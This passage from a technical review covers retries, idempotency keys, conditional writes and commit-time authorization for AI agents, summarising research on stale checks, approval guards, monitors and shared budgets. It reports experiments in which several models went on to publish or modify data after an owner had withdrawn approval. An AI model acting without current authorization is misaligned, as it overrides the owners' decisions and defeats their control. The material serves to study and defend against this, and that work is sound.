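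A service should not treat two identical requests as one, because a customer may want two identical coffees. Ding and Freedman reject this approach because programs legitimately make the same call twice in a row. A key lets the caller show whether a request is a retry or a new order.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes such a contract. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the first reply for each key once the operation has begun to run, and returns that reply to every repeat. If a repeat has different parameters, Stripe returns an error. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a repeat with that key then starts a new operation. Stripe therefore tells developers to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request. If the outcome is still unknown, they should look up the payment or contact support rather than retry with the old key or a new one.

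Stripe's version 1 also saves server errors. If the original request ended in a 500 error, every repeat returns the same error, even if the charge went through. This prevents a double charge, but a client that follows the "repeat until acknowledged" policy never receives a success. Version 2 comes closer to the conditions in the proof because it tries to finish failed or partly failed work, returns an updated reply, and keeps its keys for 30 days.

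There is no common standard yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

### How a retry destroys a corrected file

Repeating a file write can do harm if somebody else has written to the file in between. It seems safer than repeating a charge, because a write that puts the same text in notes.md is idempotent. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, says that when several identical requests of this kind reach a server, "no harm is done". Lyu and colleagues also call such repeats harmless, but that is true only of repeats in a row.

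Suppose notes.md is on a remote storage service and the guard waits 20 seconds before it repeats a write:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The wrapper sends version A, which contains the agent's new date |
| 10 s | The write times out |
| 20 s | A colleague saves version B, which corrects a mistake elsewhere in the file |
| 30 s | The guard sends version A again, and it replaces version B |

The path rule doesn't prevent this. The loop repeats the write without checking the path again, and another check would pass anyway because notes.md is still inside /project/. The agent receives a success message, and the colleague isn't notified.

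Let *x* be the old file, *f* the write that sets it to A, and *g* the colleague's save, which sets it to B. Idempotence means that *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), which holds because both sides are A. If the original write took effect, the colleague's save then makes the file *g*(*f*(*x*)) = B, and the retry changes it back to *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = A. The definition doesn't cover a *g* between the two *f*s. The blog post *Faux idempotence* warns that an attempt to apply X twice nearly always ends up as X, Y, X, with Y outside the programmer's control.

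The risk from a retried write depends on how often others save the file and how long the retry takes, so "nearly always" is too strong for a file that only one person uses. If colleagues save notes.md every ten minutes on average, the formula for counter collisions gives a chance of about 3% that one of them saves it during a 20-second pause. If the model itself repeats the write five minutes later, the chance is about 39%.

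A caller can also overwrite its own newer write. Ding and Freedman describe a client that sets a value to 10, gets no reply, and sets it to 20 while the first request is still being retried. If the retry arrives last, the value ends up as 10. In the same way, an agent can undo its own work if it starts its next edit before an earlier write is settled.

Restarting a whole task is also risky. In *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, an older version of the web standard, Fielding warns that a sequence of requests may not be idempotent even if each request is. Suppose an agent copies draft.md over notes.md and then replaces draft.md with a new outline. Either step is safe to repeat by itself, but running both again copies the outline over notes.md and destroys the draft text saved there.

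A delayed original request can do the same damage as a retry. In an example from Google Cloud's *Request preconditions*, a client asks the storage service to delete file.txt, but a router loses its connection and holds the request. The client gets no reply, sends a second delete request that succeeds, and a minute later uploads a new file.txt. The router then recovers and forwards the original request, which deletes the new file. The client is no longer listening, so it misses the service's confirmation. In the notes.md example, version A could arrive at 40 seconds and replace B even if the guard never retried.

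### Testing the remedies on the file

Reading the file before a retry doesn't protect other people's edits if the guard checks only for the agent's own write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended effect is present and repeats the call only if it is absent. At 30 seconds, this check would find B instead of A. It would report the effect as absent whether A never arrived or the colleague had replaced it, so the wrapper would send A again and overwrite B. A better check also compares the file with the version the agent first read, and stops the retry if the file matches neither that version nor A. This would protect B, although the retry could still overwrite a change saved between the check and the write.

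The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues propose also sends a key, which helps if version A took effect before the colleague's save. In that case, the service recognizes the key at 30 seconds, returns the saved reply and leaves B alone. If A never arrived, the service has no record of the key, so it treats the retry as a new request and replaces B with A. The key can't prevent this because it only stops a request from taking effect twice.

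Even when the key works, the agent may wrongly assume after a retry that the file still contains A. AWS specifies that a repeated request gets the original response even if the underlying state has changed since, so the response confirms only that the write succeeded.

A conditional write protects B in both cases if every attempt carries the version tag from the agent's original read. By 30 seconds that tag is out of date, so the storage service rejects the retry, and it would reject a delayed original for the same reason. Google Cloud recommends this method for file.txt because it works regardless of when the request arrives or how often the client sends it.

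The tag must identify a version, not just its contents. Suppose version A takes effect and the colleague then restores the old text. If the service computes tags from the contents, the old tag becomes valid again, and the retry will replace the restored text with version A. Google Cloud gives each stored object a generation number and recommends using these numbers over ETags for most conditions.

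After a refusal, the agent can't be sure who changed the tag, because its own write may have done so. Suppose nobody else touches notes.md, version A takes effect and the reply gets lost. The retry still names the old version, so the service refuses it, even though the write succeeded. A design note for RAMCloud, the storage system in which Lee and colleagues built their mechanism, describes this case and concludes that the correct answer would have been "success". A passage from the HTTP standard, which Lashchev quotes in a mailing-list discussion, lets a server report success if it has verified that the requested final state is already in place.

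Otherwise the agent has to read the file again. If it finds A, it has nothing left to do. If it finds B, the contents may not show whether A was ever there. This hardly matters when the task is to correct a date, because the agent can check the date in B and correct it if it is wrong. It matters much more if the agent was supposed to add $40 to a total in the file, because a changed total doesn't show whether that $40 is already included. The agent then needs other evidence, such as an older version of the file or an identifier stored with each change.

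Backups make the overwrite reversible, but they don't prevent it. A copy made before the original attempt at 0 seconds would contain the old text and not B, so the guard has to make a new copy before every attempt. It can't do this for a delayed original, because that request's arrival time is unpredictable. Storage that keeps every replaced version allows recovery in this case too.

An undo can also cause damage. Lyu et al. have each tool register a way to reverse a write before making it, such as restoring the configuration that the write replaced. If somebody used this method to undo version A after the colleague had saved B, it would restore the text from before A and erase B. The undo therefore needs a condition too. Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the loss, but neither the agent nor the colleague has received an error.

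The table compares the outcomes for version B. In the last column, version A is still in flight at 30 seconds and arrives at 40.

| Response to the timeout | A took effect before B | A never arrived | A arrives at 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the write | B lost | B lost | B lost |
| Repeat it if the file does not contain A | B lost | B lost | B lost |
| Repeat it with the same key | B kept | B lost | B lost |
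| Send every attempt with the version tag | B kept | B kept | B kept |
| Do nothing | B kept | B kept | B lost |

A key stops one request from having two effects, while a conditional write stops a request from replacing something the caller hasn't read. A $40 charge needs a key because it doesn't replace an earlier version that a condition could name. An edit to a shared file needs a condition. When a program creates a file under a name chosen in advance, on condition that the name is free, the name also serves as a key, because the service refuses any repeat while that file exists.

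A write works best when it carries both a key and a condition. If version A took effect, the service recognizes the key and returns the saved success, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a refusal. If A never arrived, the condition stops the retry from overwriting B. After a refusal, the agent has to use a new key for its revised text, since that is a different request.

### How a key can fail

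An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if every attempt uses the same key. This is harder to ensure with agents than with ordinary programs, because a model often generates a request again when it retries, instead of resending the original.

Suppose an agent posts "Release 2.4 is out", the call times out, and the model tries again with "Version 2.4 is now available". If the harness computes the idempotency key from the text, the new wording produces a new key and the service publishes both posts. If the harness keeps the old key, a service with Stripe's rules rejects the retry because the parameters have changed. Rejection is better because it prevents a duplicate post, but the agent may respond by choosing a new key. Stripe warns against using a new key until the caller has established that the original operation did not succeed and is no longer running.

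Models also change keys for no good reason. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* describes agents that sent the original request without a key and added one only on the retry, and others that put "-retry1" at the end of the old key. The service treats both kinds of retry as new requests.

Software can make the same mistake. Stripe's libraries generate a key automatically and reuse it for their own retries. An application that retries by calling the library again, or after a restart, has to create and store the key itself. The loop in the example guard calls the write tool again for each attempt, so if that tool used such a library without setting the key, four attempts could carry four different keys.

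Adding the time to a key creates another weakness. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as

*k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket),

where the payload is the content of the request and a hash is a short code computed from the inputs. Any change to an input gives a different code. A time bucket is a fixed interval, so that all requests made between 12:00 and 12:05, for instance, count as having the same time. The bucket allows the agent to repeat an action deliberately later on. Within one call, their wrapper computes the key once and reuses it, so its own retries are safe. The trouble starts when the model requests the action again or the wrapper restarts and computes a new key. An attempt at 12:04:50 and a repeat at 12:05:10 fall into different buckets and get different keys.

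If a request is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket of *L* seconds, a repeat *d* seconds later has a *d*/*L* chance of falling in the next bucket, where *d* is less than *L*. For five-minute buckets and a 20-second delay, that is about one in fifteen. Longer buckets reduce this chance but make the service more likely to mistake a new request for a repeat. For example, if a customer orders two identical coffees within the same bucket, the service reports success on the second order without filling it. AWS advises developers not to use timestamps as keys, because clocks disagree and different clients may use the same timestamp.

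A correct key also stops working once the service has deleted it. An agent that resumes a stalled task after a weekend may send a three-day-old key to a service that keeps keys for only 24 hours. The service may then run the request a second time, and Lee and colleagues point out that with simple expiry this can go undetected. Their system instead requires each client to keep renewing a lease, a registration that otherwise expires. The server checks the lease on every request, so it can reject a retry whose record it has deleted. The rejection may not show whether the original request succeeded, but it does signal a problem. The payment company Adyen keeps keys for at least seven days but doesn't compare them across its regional endpoints, so a retry sent to another region may run again even before the key expires.

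The harness is the safest place to manage keys. It can generate one random key for each intended action, save it with the exact content before the first attempt, and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* recommends fixing one key per intended action in this way. The hard part is deciding which tool calls belong to the same action. If the model sends a reworded post, no simple rule can determine whether it means to retry the first post or publish another. To avoid guessing, the harness could number each unresolved write and offer the model a separate tool that resends the saved request under that number. The model could still create a duplicate by writing a new request instead of using the tool.

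## Experiments on stale checks and stale approvals

Researchers have only recently begun to test stale checks in AI agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers on the software layer through which agents act and classed only two as studies of this flaw. That count is a little too low, because Rashidi gave each paper a single category and concedes that the search was not exhaustive. Several more studies appeared between July and September 2026, but nearly all the evidence comes from test tasks in which the experimenters themselves arranged the change that made the check stale. None measures how often this failure occurs in everyday agent sessions.

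### Agents that read first and write later

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, the first set of test tasks for the flaw. They started from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and office files, and kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve injected instructions. They then reviewed each task's reference solution by hand and labeled the task vulnerable if an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. They labeled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

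Such a label means that a badly timed change could make the agent act on old information. It doesn't show that harm would follow, and the study reports no runs that tested this by changing an inbox or a calendar.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses with GPT-4o as the agent. In one, a model reworded the user's request, so that "check if the file exists, then open it" became "open the file only if it exists at the time of access". This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Rewording can't do much when the agent has no tool that checks and acts in one step.

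In another defense, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and listed every ordered pair of tools that might form a check followed by a write that depends on it. A monitor then compared the agent's calls with this list to detect risky sequences. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.

The remaining defense joined a risky pair of tools into one. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, but the published logs suggest that this figure overstates the method's benefit. In one task, the agent listed the Slack channels, read the messages in four of them and composed a reply about a lost coffee mug. The monitor swapped in a joined tool only after these steps, and that tool listed the channels again and posted the reply. The reply still depended on the messages the agent had read earlier,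 and the paper describes no step that compares the new channel list with the old one.

All three defenses together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The paper doesn't explain why that 12% is so far below the 83% of tasks (55 of 66) that had vulnerable plans. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since catching 14% of 56 vulnerable tasks would mean flagging about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the defenses reduced the number of flagged runs by about three, as measured by a monitor that misses most vulnerabilities.

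### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, changed the state during the run. They tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites. In some of these 14 cases, the layout moved, so that a click landed on something else. In others, a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit had decided to buy. In the rest, something with a time limit, such as a one-time password, expired.

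Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five cases where the layout changed, because they select a button by its identity on the page rather than its position on the screen. They failed the remaining nine because the price next to the right button can still change.

These results show that the agents had no working protection, but they don't show how often the agents would need it, because the purpose-built pages changed on a schedule. Two of the five live cases are also mild. They count the agent as failing if it reports a share or Bitcoin price that has changed since it looked, which would also happen to a person reading the price aloud.

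Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that had failed everything. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, a validator reads the record and, if it finds a change, cancels the action and alerts the user. With this check, the agent made no stale action in ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the system prompt, by contrast, made no measurable difference.

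It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the validation and the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. Deliberate attempts to make a change land in that gap succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with one approach and 3 times in 1,000 with another. For accidental changes, the formula for counter collisions gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a page changes every ten seconds on average, the chance that it will change is 63% during ten seconds of planning and about 1.3% during the gap.

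The validator cancels the action after almost any change, including a refreshed advertisement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these needless interruptions but don't report how common they are. The frequency matters because a guard that blocked every click would have scored just as well.

### Harmless changes and harmful ones

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a PostgreSQL database to measure the effect of needless refusals. The experiment covered 16 operations, such as deleting a file, granting a role or promoting a snapshot of data to general use. A second program changed the state between the guard's check and the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, as when the snapshot failed its validation, but others, such as a new audit entry on the same record, did not.

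A guard that checked first and then wrote unconditionally made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, exactly as many as a program with no check. Two other designs put the check into the write itself, and neither made any unsafe writes in the main test. They differed in how many good writes they refused:

- A guard that required the record to be at the expected version blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change.
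- A guard that tested the relevant facts, such as "validation passed and not yet promoted", blocked none of them.

The second design depends on the developer listing the right facts. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that involved facts outside the list, and all five got past the guard. A version check detects changes to the record itself without such a list, so it is the more cautious choice for a developer who isn't sure which fields matter, provided that restarting after a refusal is acceptable.

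The same study supports keeping version numbers in the harness. When the guard relied on the number the model had written into its request, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. An outdated write can pass this check if the model gives a different number from the one it had seen and the record has since advanced to that number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number in 43.7% of its requests, and its rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%. When the guard used the number the runtime had recorded at the time of the read, it allowed no unsafe writes.

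### Approvals that did not fit the action

An approval can lapse while the file stays the same, so checking the file's version tag won't detect the lapse. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all of these faults.

In five of them, an approval still applied after something it depended on had changed. For instance, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy.

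The other twelve needed no change, because the approval never covered what the product executed. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments. Another treated approval for one machine as permission to act on a different one. In Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at a particular commit (a fixed version of the code) and get the latest code from a branch with the same name. Checking again just before execution would catch such faults only if the guard also compared the exact action with the approved one.

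The 17 advisories in the collection show that the flaw reached products in everyday use, but they can't show how common it is. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, and the collection includes only faults that a vendor disclosed and fixed.

### What must hold at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called *commit-time authorization*. It applies at the moment of commit, when a change becomes permanent, and has five conditions:

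- The approval is still in force and names this exact action.
- The facts behind the approval, such as the version of a file, still hold.
- Any steps that had to finish first have finished.
- The request about to run matches the approved one in its target and contents.
- Nobody has canceled the task or the branch of work that the action belongs to.

All the evidence must belong to the same approval. If *J* stands for one approval together with its evidence, the rule requires

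∃*J* ∀*i*: *J* satisfies condition *i*,

meaning that a single *J* satisfies every condition. A careless guard might test only

∀*i* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies condition *i*,

which lets a different *J* satisfy each condition. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but soon withdraws it. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3. The careless guard finds an approval in force (number 3) and evidence that matches the current version (from number 4), so it allows a change that no current approval covers.

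CommitGate, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, runs in front of the *sink*, the component that makes the change. It gets signed evidence from the services responsible for each fact, because an agent could pass on false or outdated claims. It then looks for a single approval that meets all the conditions. This result is provisional, and the sink checks the authority again within the same lock or database transaction as the write.

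That isn't possible when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, since neither can lock the other's data. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action on one version, and the sink uses it up in the same step as the write. However, a reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. In one test, the service issued a reservation at time 10 with an expiry at time 12, the owner withdrew the approval at 11, and the permit still worked until 12. If a reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the sink may accept it for up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a withdrawal might take 1.002 seconds to take full effect.

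Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that every write in the sink's log had a complete, valid approval at the moment it took place, and that nobody can use a reservation twice. The main proof assumes that all writes go through the sink and that the check and the write form one atomic step. Santos-Grueiro also used Lean to confirm that the guarantee fails without these assumptions, for example if a program applies an earlier decision after a withdrawal. Ruling out the mixed evidence in the ticket example also requires assuming that the issuing services are honest and never reuse an identifier. The proofs apply to a mathematical model. They don't cover the services' Python code or crash recovery, and they can't show that the policy lists every relevant fact.

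### What agents did after an approval was withdrawn

A guard would matter less if agents noticed such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, with instructions that let the agent make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, an owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent was told nothing, received a notice or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model had 36 runs in each of these three setups. The table shows the number of runs in which each model completed the task without authority when no guard was in place.

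| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's filter refused the others.

The figures without a signal are partly unfair to the models, because they could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes. They could have found the other 14 with their ordinary reading tools, yet the four models with complete data still finished between 8 and 13 of those runs without authority.

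Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but a notice can arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents had to fix a bug and publish the result to a production server, but the owner withdrew permission after the agents had read the approval. When the server checked only the version of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval at commit, they never published without permission. In 11 of 12 runs they published to a separately approved test server instead, and in the remaining run they stopped.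 A refusal therefore doesn't have to end the task, although the instructions had named the test server as the fallback. The two smaller models rarely finished even when nobody withdrew permission, so their runs provide little evidence about the effect of a refusal.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the official scorer gave full marks to changes that agents made after the customer's approval had ended, because the scorer checks only the final state of the database.

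### Tests of checks at commit

Santos-Grueiro also compared the guards on three small services, with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions. A final recheck before the write let through nine of the unauthorized actions, including all three in which the change came just after the recheck. CommitGate with an atomic sink let through none and allowed all 12 authorized actions. An atomic sink without CommitGate did equally well, so the protection came from the atomic check. CommitGate's main advantages are that it selects among several approvals and can report the reason for a refusal. The sink and the scorer apply the same rule, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

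In a test with separate approval and ticket services, a conditional write with a version tag gave no protection when only the approval had changed. The agent framework LangChain has a related weakness: it shows a reviewer the state when the model requests a write, accepts the approval later and then executes the write without rechecking the state. In 23 runs with a change between the request and execution, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized writes, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs.

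CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Competition for the same record was a bigger problem. When 16 workers held reservations for one ticket, only one could write, because its write changed the version and invalidated the other 15 reservations.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, binds the approval to the action with a cryptographic token:

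*token* = MAC_*k*(action, security state, *n*).

MAC stands for message authentication code, which only someone with the secret key *k* can compute. The security state includes the approval, the policy and the agent's authority. The sink accepts each number *n* only once. At commit, the sink recomputes the code from the current action and state. If either has changed in a way that matters, the codes differ and the sink refuses the action.

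Shu took 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo runs and had a separate program change the circumstances after approval. This made 4,403 of the calls invalid and left 5,899 valid.

| What the guard compared at commit | Invalid calls carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing (check at approval only) | 4,403 |
| The action | 2,665 |
| The security state | 1,719 |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions carried out every valid call, so the full check didn't succeed by refusing everything. However, the changes were artificial, and Shu discarded the first version of the experiment because its validation was circular.

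On 2,560 attacks from the test suite of CONTINUITY, a competing system, the token method let through 25% and CONTINUITY let through none. Most of the failures involved facts that the token left out, such as where a piece of data had come from. CONTINUITY also fails in some cases. Santos-Grueiro found that it would use a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8. Each of these perfect scores holds for a particular list of facts, so a developer who adopts one of the systems still has to work out which facts matter for the task.

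### When the outside service offers no atomic step

The strongest results in these experiments all depend on a sink that can check and act in one step. An airline's website or an email provider usually doesn't offer agents such an operation. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser can't freeze a page while an agent clicks, or accept a click only if the price is still $500. They propose that browsers add both. CommitGate's reservations don't solve the problem, because the outside service would have to recognize them and use them up.

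A guard can still lock the approval record while it sends the request, so that a withdrawal takes effect either before the request leaves or after. The owner then knows whether the withdrawal came in time. The lock does not cover the service's own data, so the price may still change while the request is on its way. The guard can only check the price as late as possible and accept the remaining gap.

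Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop a request it has already sent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. A remote worker carries out the action anyway, because a queue at the provider had already accepted the agent's message. In the paper's small set of test runs, a scheduled action still went through after a cancellation, and after the system had stopped issuing new permissions. A *fence*, which is a block at the service itself that rejects any work under the old authority, did stop the action.

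Zhu and Wang conclude that if a service offers no fence, expiry time, final receipt or reliable way to look up pending work, nobody can certify that the work has stopped. The reason is the same as for late commits.

An agent can reverse a hotel booking afterwards, but as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, no compensating action can undo a disclosure to outsiders. The harness can therefore hold each message to outsiders in its own outbox for a few minutes before sending it. Because the harness controls the outbox, it can check the approval and release the message in one atomic step, so withdrawing the approval during the wait still stops the message. This delays every such message, including the great majority whose approval nobody would have withdrawn.

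## Experiments with several agents sharing files, state and budgets

In the experiments on stale checks, a script or an owner changed the state while one agent worked. When several agents work together, one agent's ordinary work can invalidate what another has read, so the same fault can occur without an outsider. Researchers have tested this with shared budgets, server clusters and documents. As in the stale-check experiments, they created nearly all the conflicts on purpose.

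### Three agents with one budget

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested a spending cap similar to the example guard's shared counter. Three helper agents each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), so a cap of 60 units covered two calls but not three. Khan ran 30 trials of each version.

| Version | Cap | Trials over the cap | Calls admitted | Units spent |
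|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Budget split into three | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Budget split into three | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

The unlocked version checks the balance before a call and records the cost afterwards. All three helpers found the budget unspent because none of the calls had finished.

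The locked version reserved an estimated 31 units before each call. Two reservations would have totaled 62 units, more than the budget allowed, so it admitted one helper and refused the others, although two calls would have used only 46. Part of this lost capacity came from refusing helpers immediately. If the second helper had waited for the first call to finish, 37 units would have been free, enough for another reservation.

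Splitting the budget did even worse under the tight cap. Each helper received 20 units, less than the estimate, so none could start. With a cap of 100, each share rose to 33 and all three calls went through.

Khan set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its answers nearly identical from run to run. As Khan acknowledges, the 30 trials are therefore closer to one result repeated 30 times. They show how the overrun happens but can't show how often. Khan also varied the cap and found that the unlocked version overran only when the three calls together cost more than the cap, so a developer who tests the faulty code with a generous budget will see nothing wrong.

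Khan's remedy uses the programming language Rust, in which a value can have a single owner. The budget is such a value, so the compiler rejects a program that copies it or hands it to two helpers. Three Rust translations of the unlocked version failed to compile. A correct lock prevents overruns just as well, and so did a four-line Python counter for a single agent, but the compiler also protects against a programmer who forgets the lock. Most of the agent frameworks Khan surveyed use Python, which has no such check.

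Khan also measured how much money the reservations tie up. The default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly reduced this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. With reasoning models, the estimate can be too low, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits as the main control for those models.

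A shared budget can stay under its cap and still be divided unfairly among agents. In a small live test, four agents sharing a five-cent cap spent four cents in total. The system granted requests in the order they arrived, so one agent got 11 calls and another got 2.

### Overruns that users reported

Khan also collected public complaints about agents that overspent. The search covered 21 open-source projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Each project offered a cost limit or had an issue about overspending in its tracker. Khan searched the trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 reports. Of these, 63 were confirmed incidents, 28 were gaps that a maintainer had acknowledged, 14 were feature requests and 5 were borderline. In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending.

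Two people independently labeled the reports with categories such as "fixed bug" and "unfixed bug". Their agreement on these labels was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The number 63 is based on different labels, so this score doesn't directly confirm it. Their agreement on the cause of each problem was only 0.44.

By that rough sorting, 27 of the 110 reports involved retry loops and 11 involved parallel helpers. Simultaneous calls therefore cause some overspending, but they are probably not the main cause. We can't tell from this collection how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned them.

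Many limits fail even with one agent. Khan ran a retry loop under a two-cent cap with five existing mechanisms, and all five exceeded it in all 30 runs. The LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen settings limited steps rather than cost. An AgentGuard-style callback and the LiteLLM proxy tracked spending, but only after each call returned. Khan's reservation system never exceeded the cap.

### Two correct agents and a bad image

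A budget guard protects one number. In other shared systems, a rule may connect several objects, and several tool calls can together break it even if no single call does. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on Kubernetes, which runs services on a cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong container image, the package that contains a service's program.

Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of those services, geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of live traffic.

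| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the cluster and finds three faulty services |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image, which would have triggered no alarm until the next release sent traffic to the canary. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too.

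Database engineers call a result *serializable* if the same agents could have produced it by running one after another. No such order exists here. B read geo before the repair, so B would have to run first, but A listed the cluster before the canary existed, so A would also have to run first.

A conditional write on each target would not have caught this. No other agent changed geo before A repaired it, and the canary's name was free when B created it. B's reading of geo was still current at 6.1 seconds. A's list was the outdated information, so catching this would have required making A's repair conditional on the list being unchanged.

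Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That is a little too generous, since A's closing check listed the canary and A dismissed it as outside the incident. A more thorough agent might have looked at the canary's image.

### Repairing work instead of blocking or repeating it

Lyu and colleagues then compared five ways of running two agents. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which uses a live Kubernetes cluster. They paired each task with a second one designed to conflict with it and ran each pair ten times per method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash.

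| Method | Canary case | Speed on all ten pairs (serial = 1) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1 | No time saved |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | About 1.5 | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93 | 0.95 aborts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4 | About 5% less correct than serial, 1.15 times the tokens |

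The 13% reflects pairs that the experimenters chose because they conflict, so it isn't a forecast for ordinary teams.

With locks, each agent reserves whatever it reads or writes until its task ends. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so both soon hold read locks, and each waits for the other to release one. The system breaks this deadlock by making one agent restart. In the canary case, B sat idle for about 21 seconds and lost its entire first attempt.

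With abort and retry, the agents run freely and the system checks at the end whether anything they read has changed. B failed that check and threw away about 32 seconds of work, although only the image was wrong.

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, asks the affected agent to repair its own work:

1. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at launch.
2. Each tool declares which objects it reads and writes, and how to undo a write if that is possible.
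3. A read returns what the agent would see if the agents had run in that order, as far as CoAgent knows at the time.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives late and the order matters, CoAgent undoes the later agents' writes, applies the late one and then restores the proper sequence.
5. When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, whose model decides what to repair.

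A tool with no undo, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of notices. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each notified the other of its changes, they would write *x* = 4, *y* = 2, *x* = 1, *y* = 0.5 and never stop. If the first agent notifies the second but not the reverse, they finish with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, the same result as running the first agent and then the second.

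In the canary case, B received a notice when A repaired geo. B then read the image again and changed only that setting on the canary, completing the repair 6.4 seconds after A's write.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state is serializable if the agents meet three conditions. First, each agent must be able to complete its task when running alone. Second, it must act only through registered tools that access only their declared objects, and it must deal with each notice before acting again. Third, it must judge correctly whether a change matters and repair exactly the work that depended on it.

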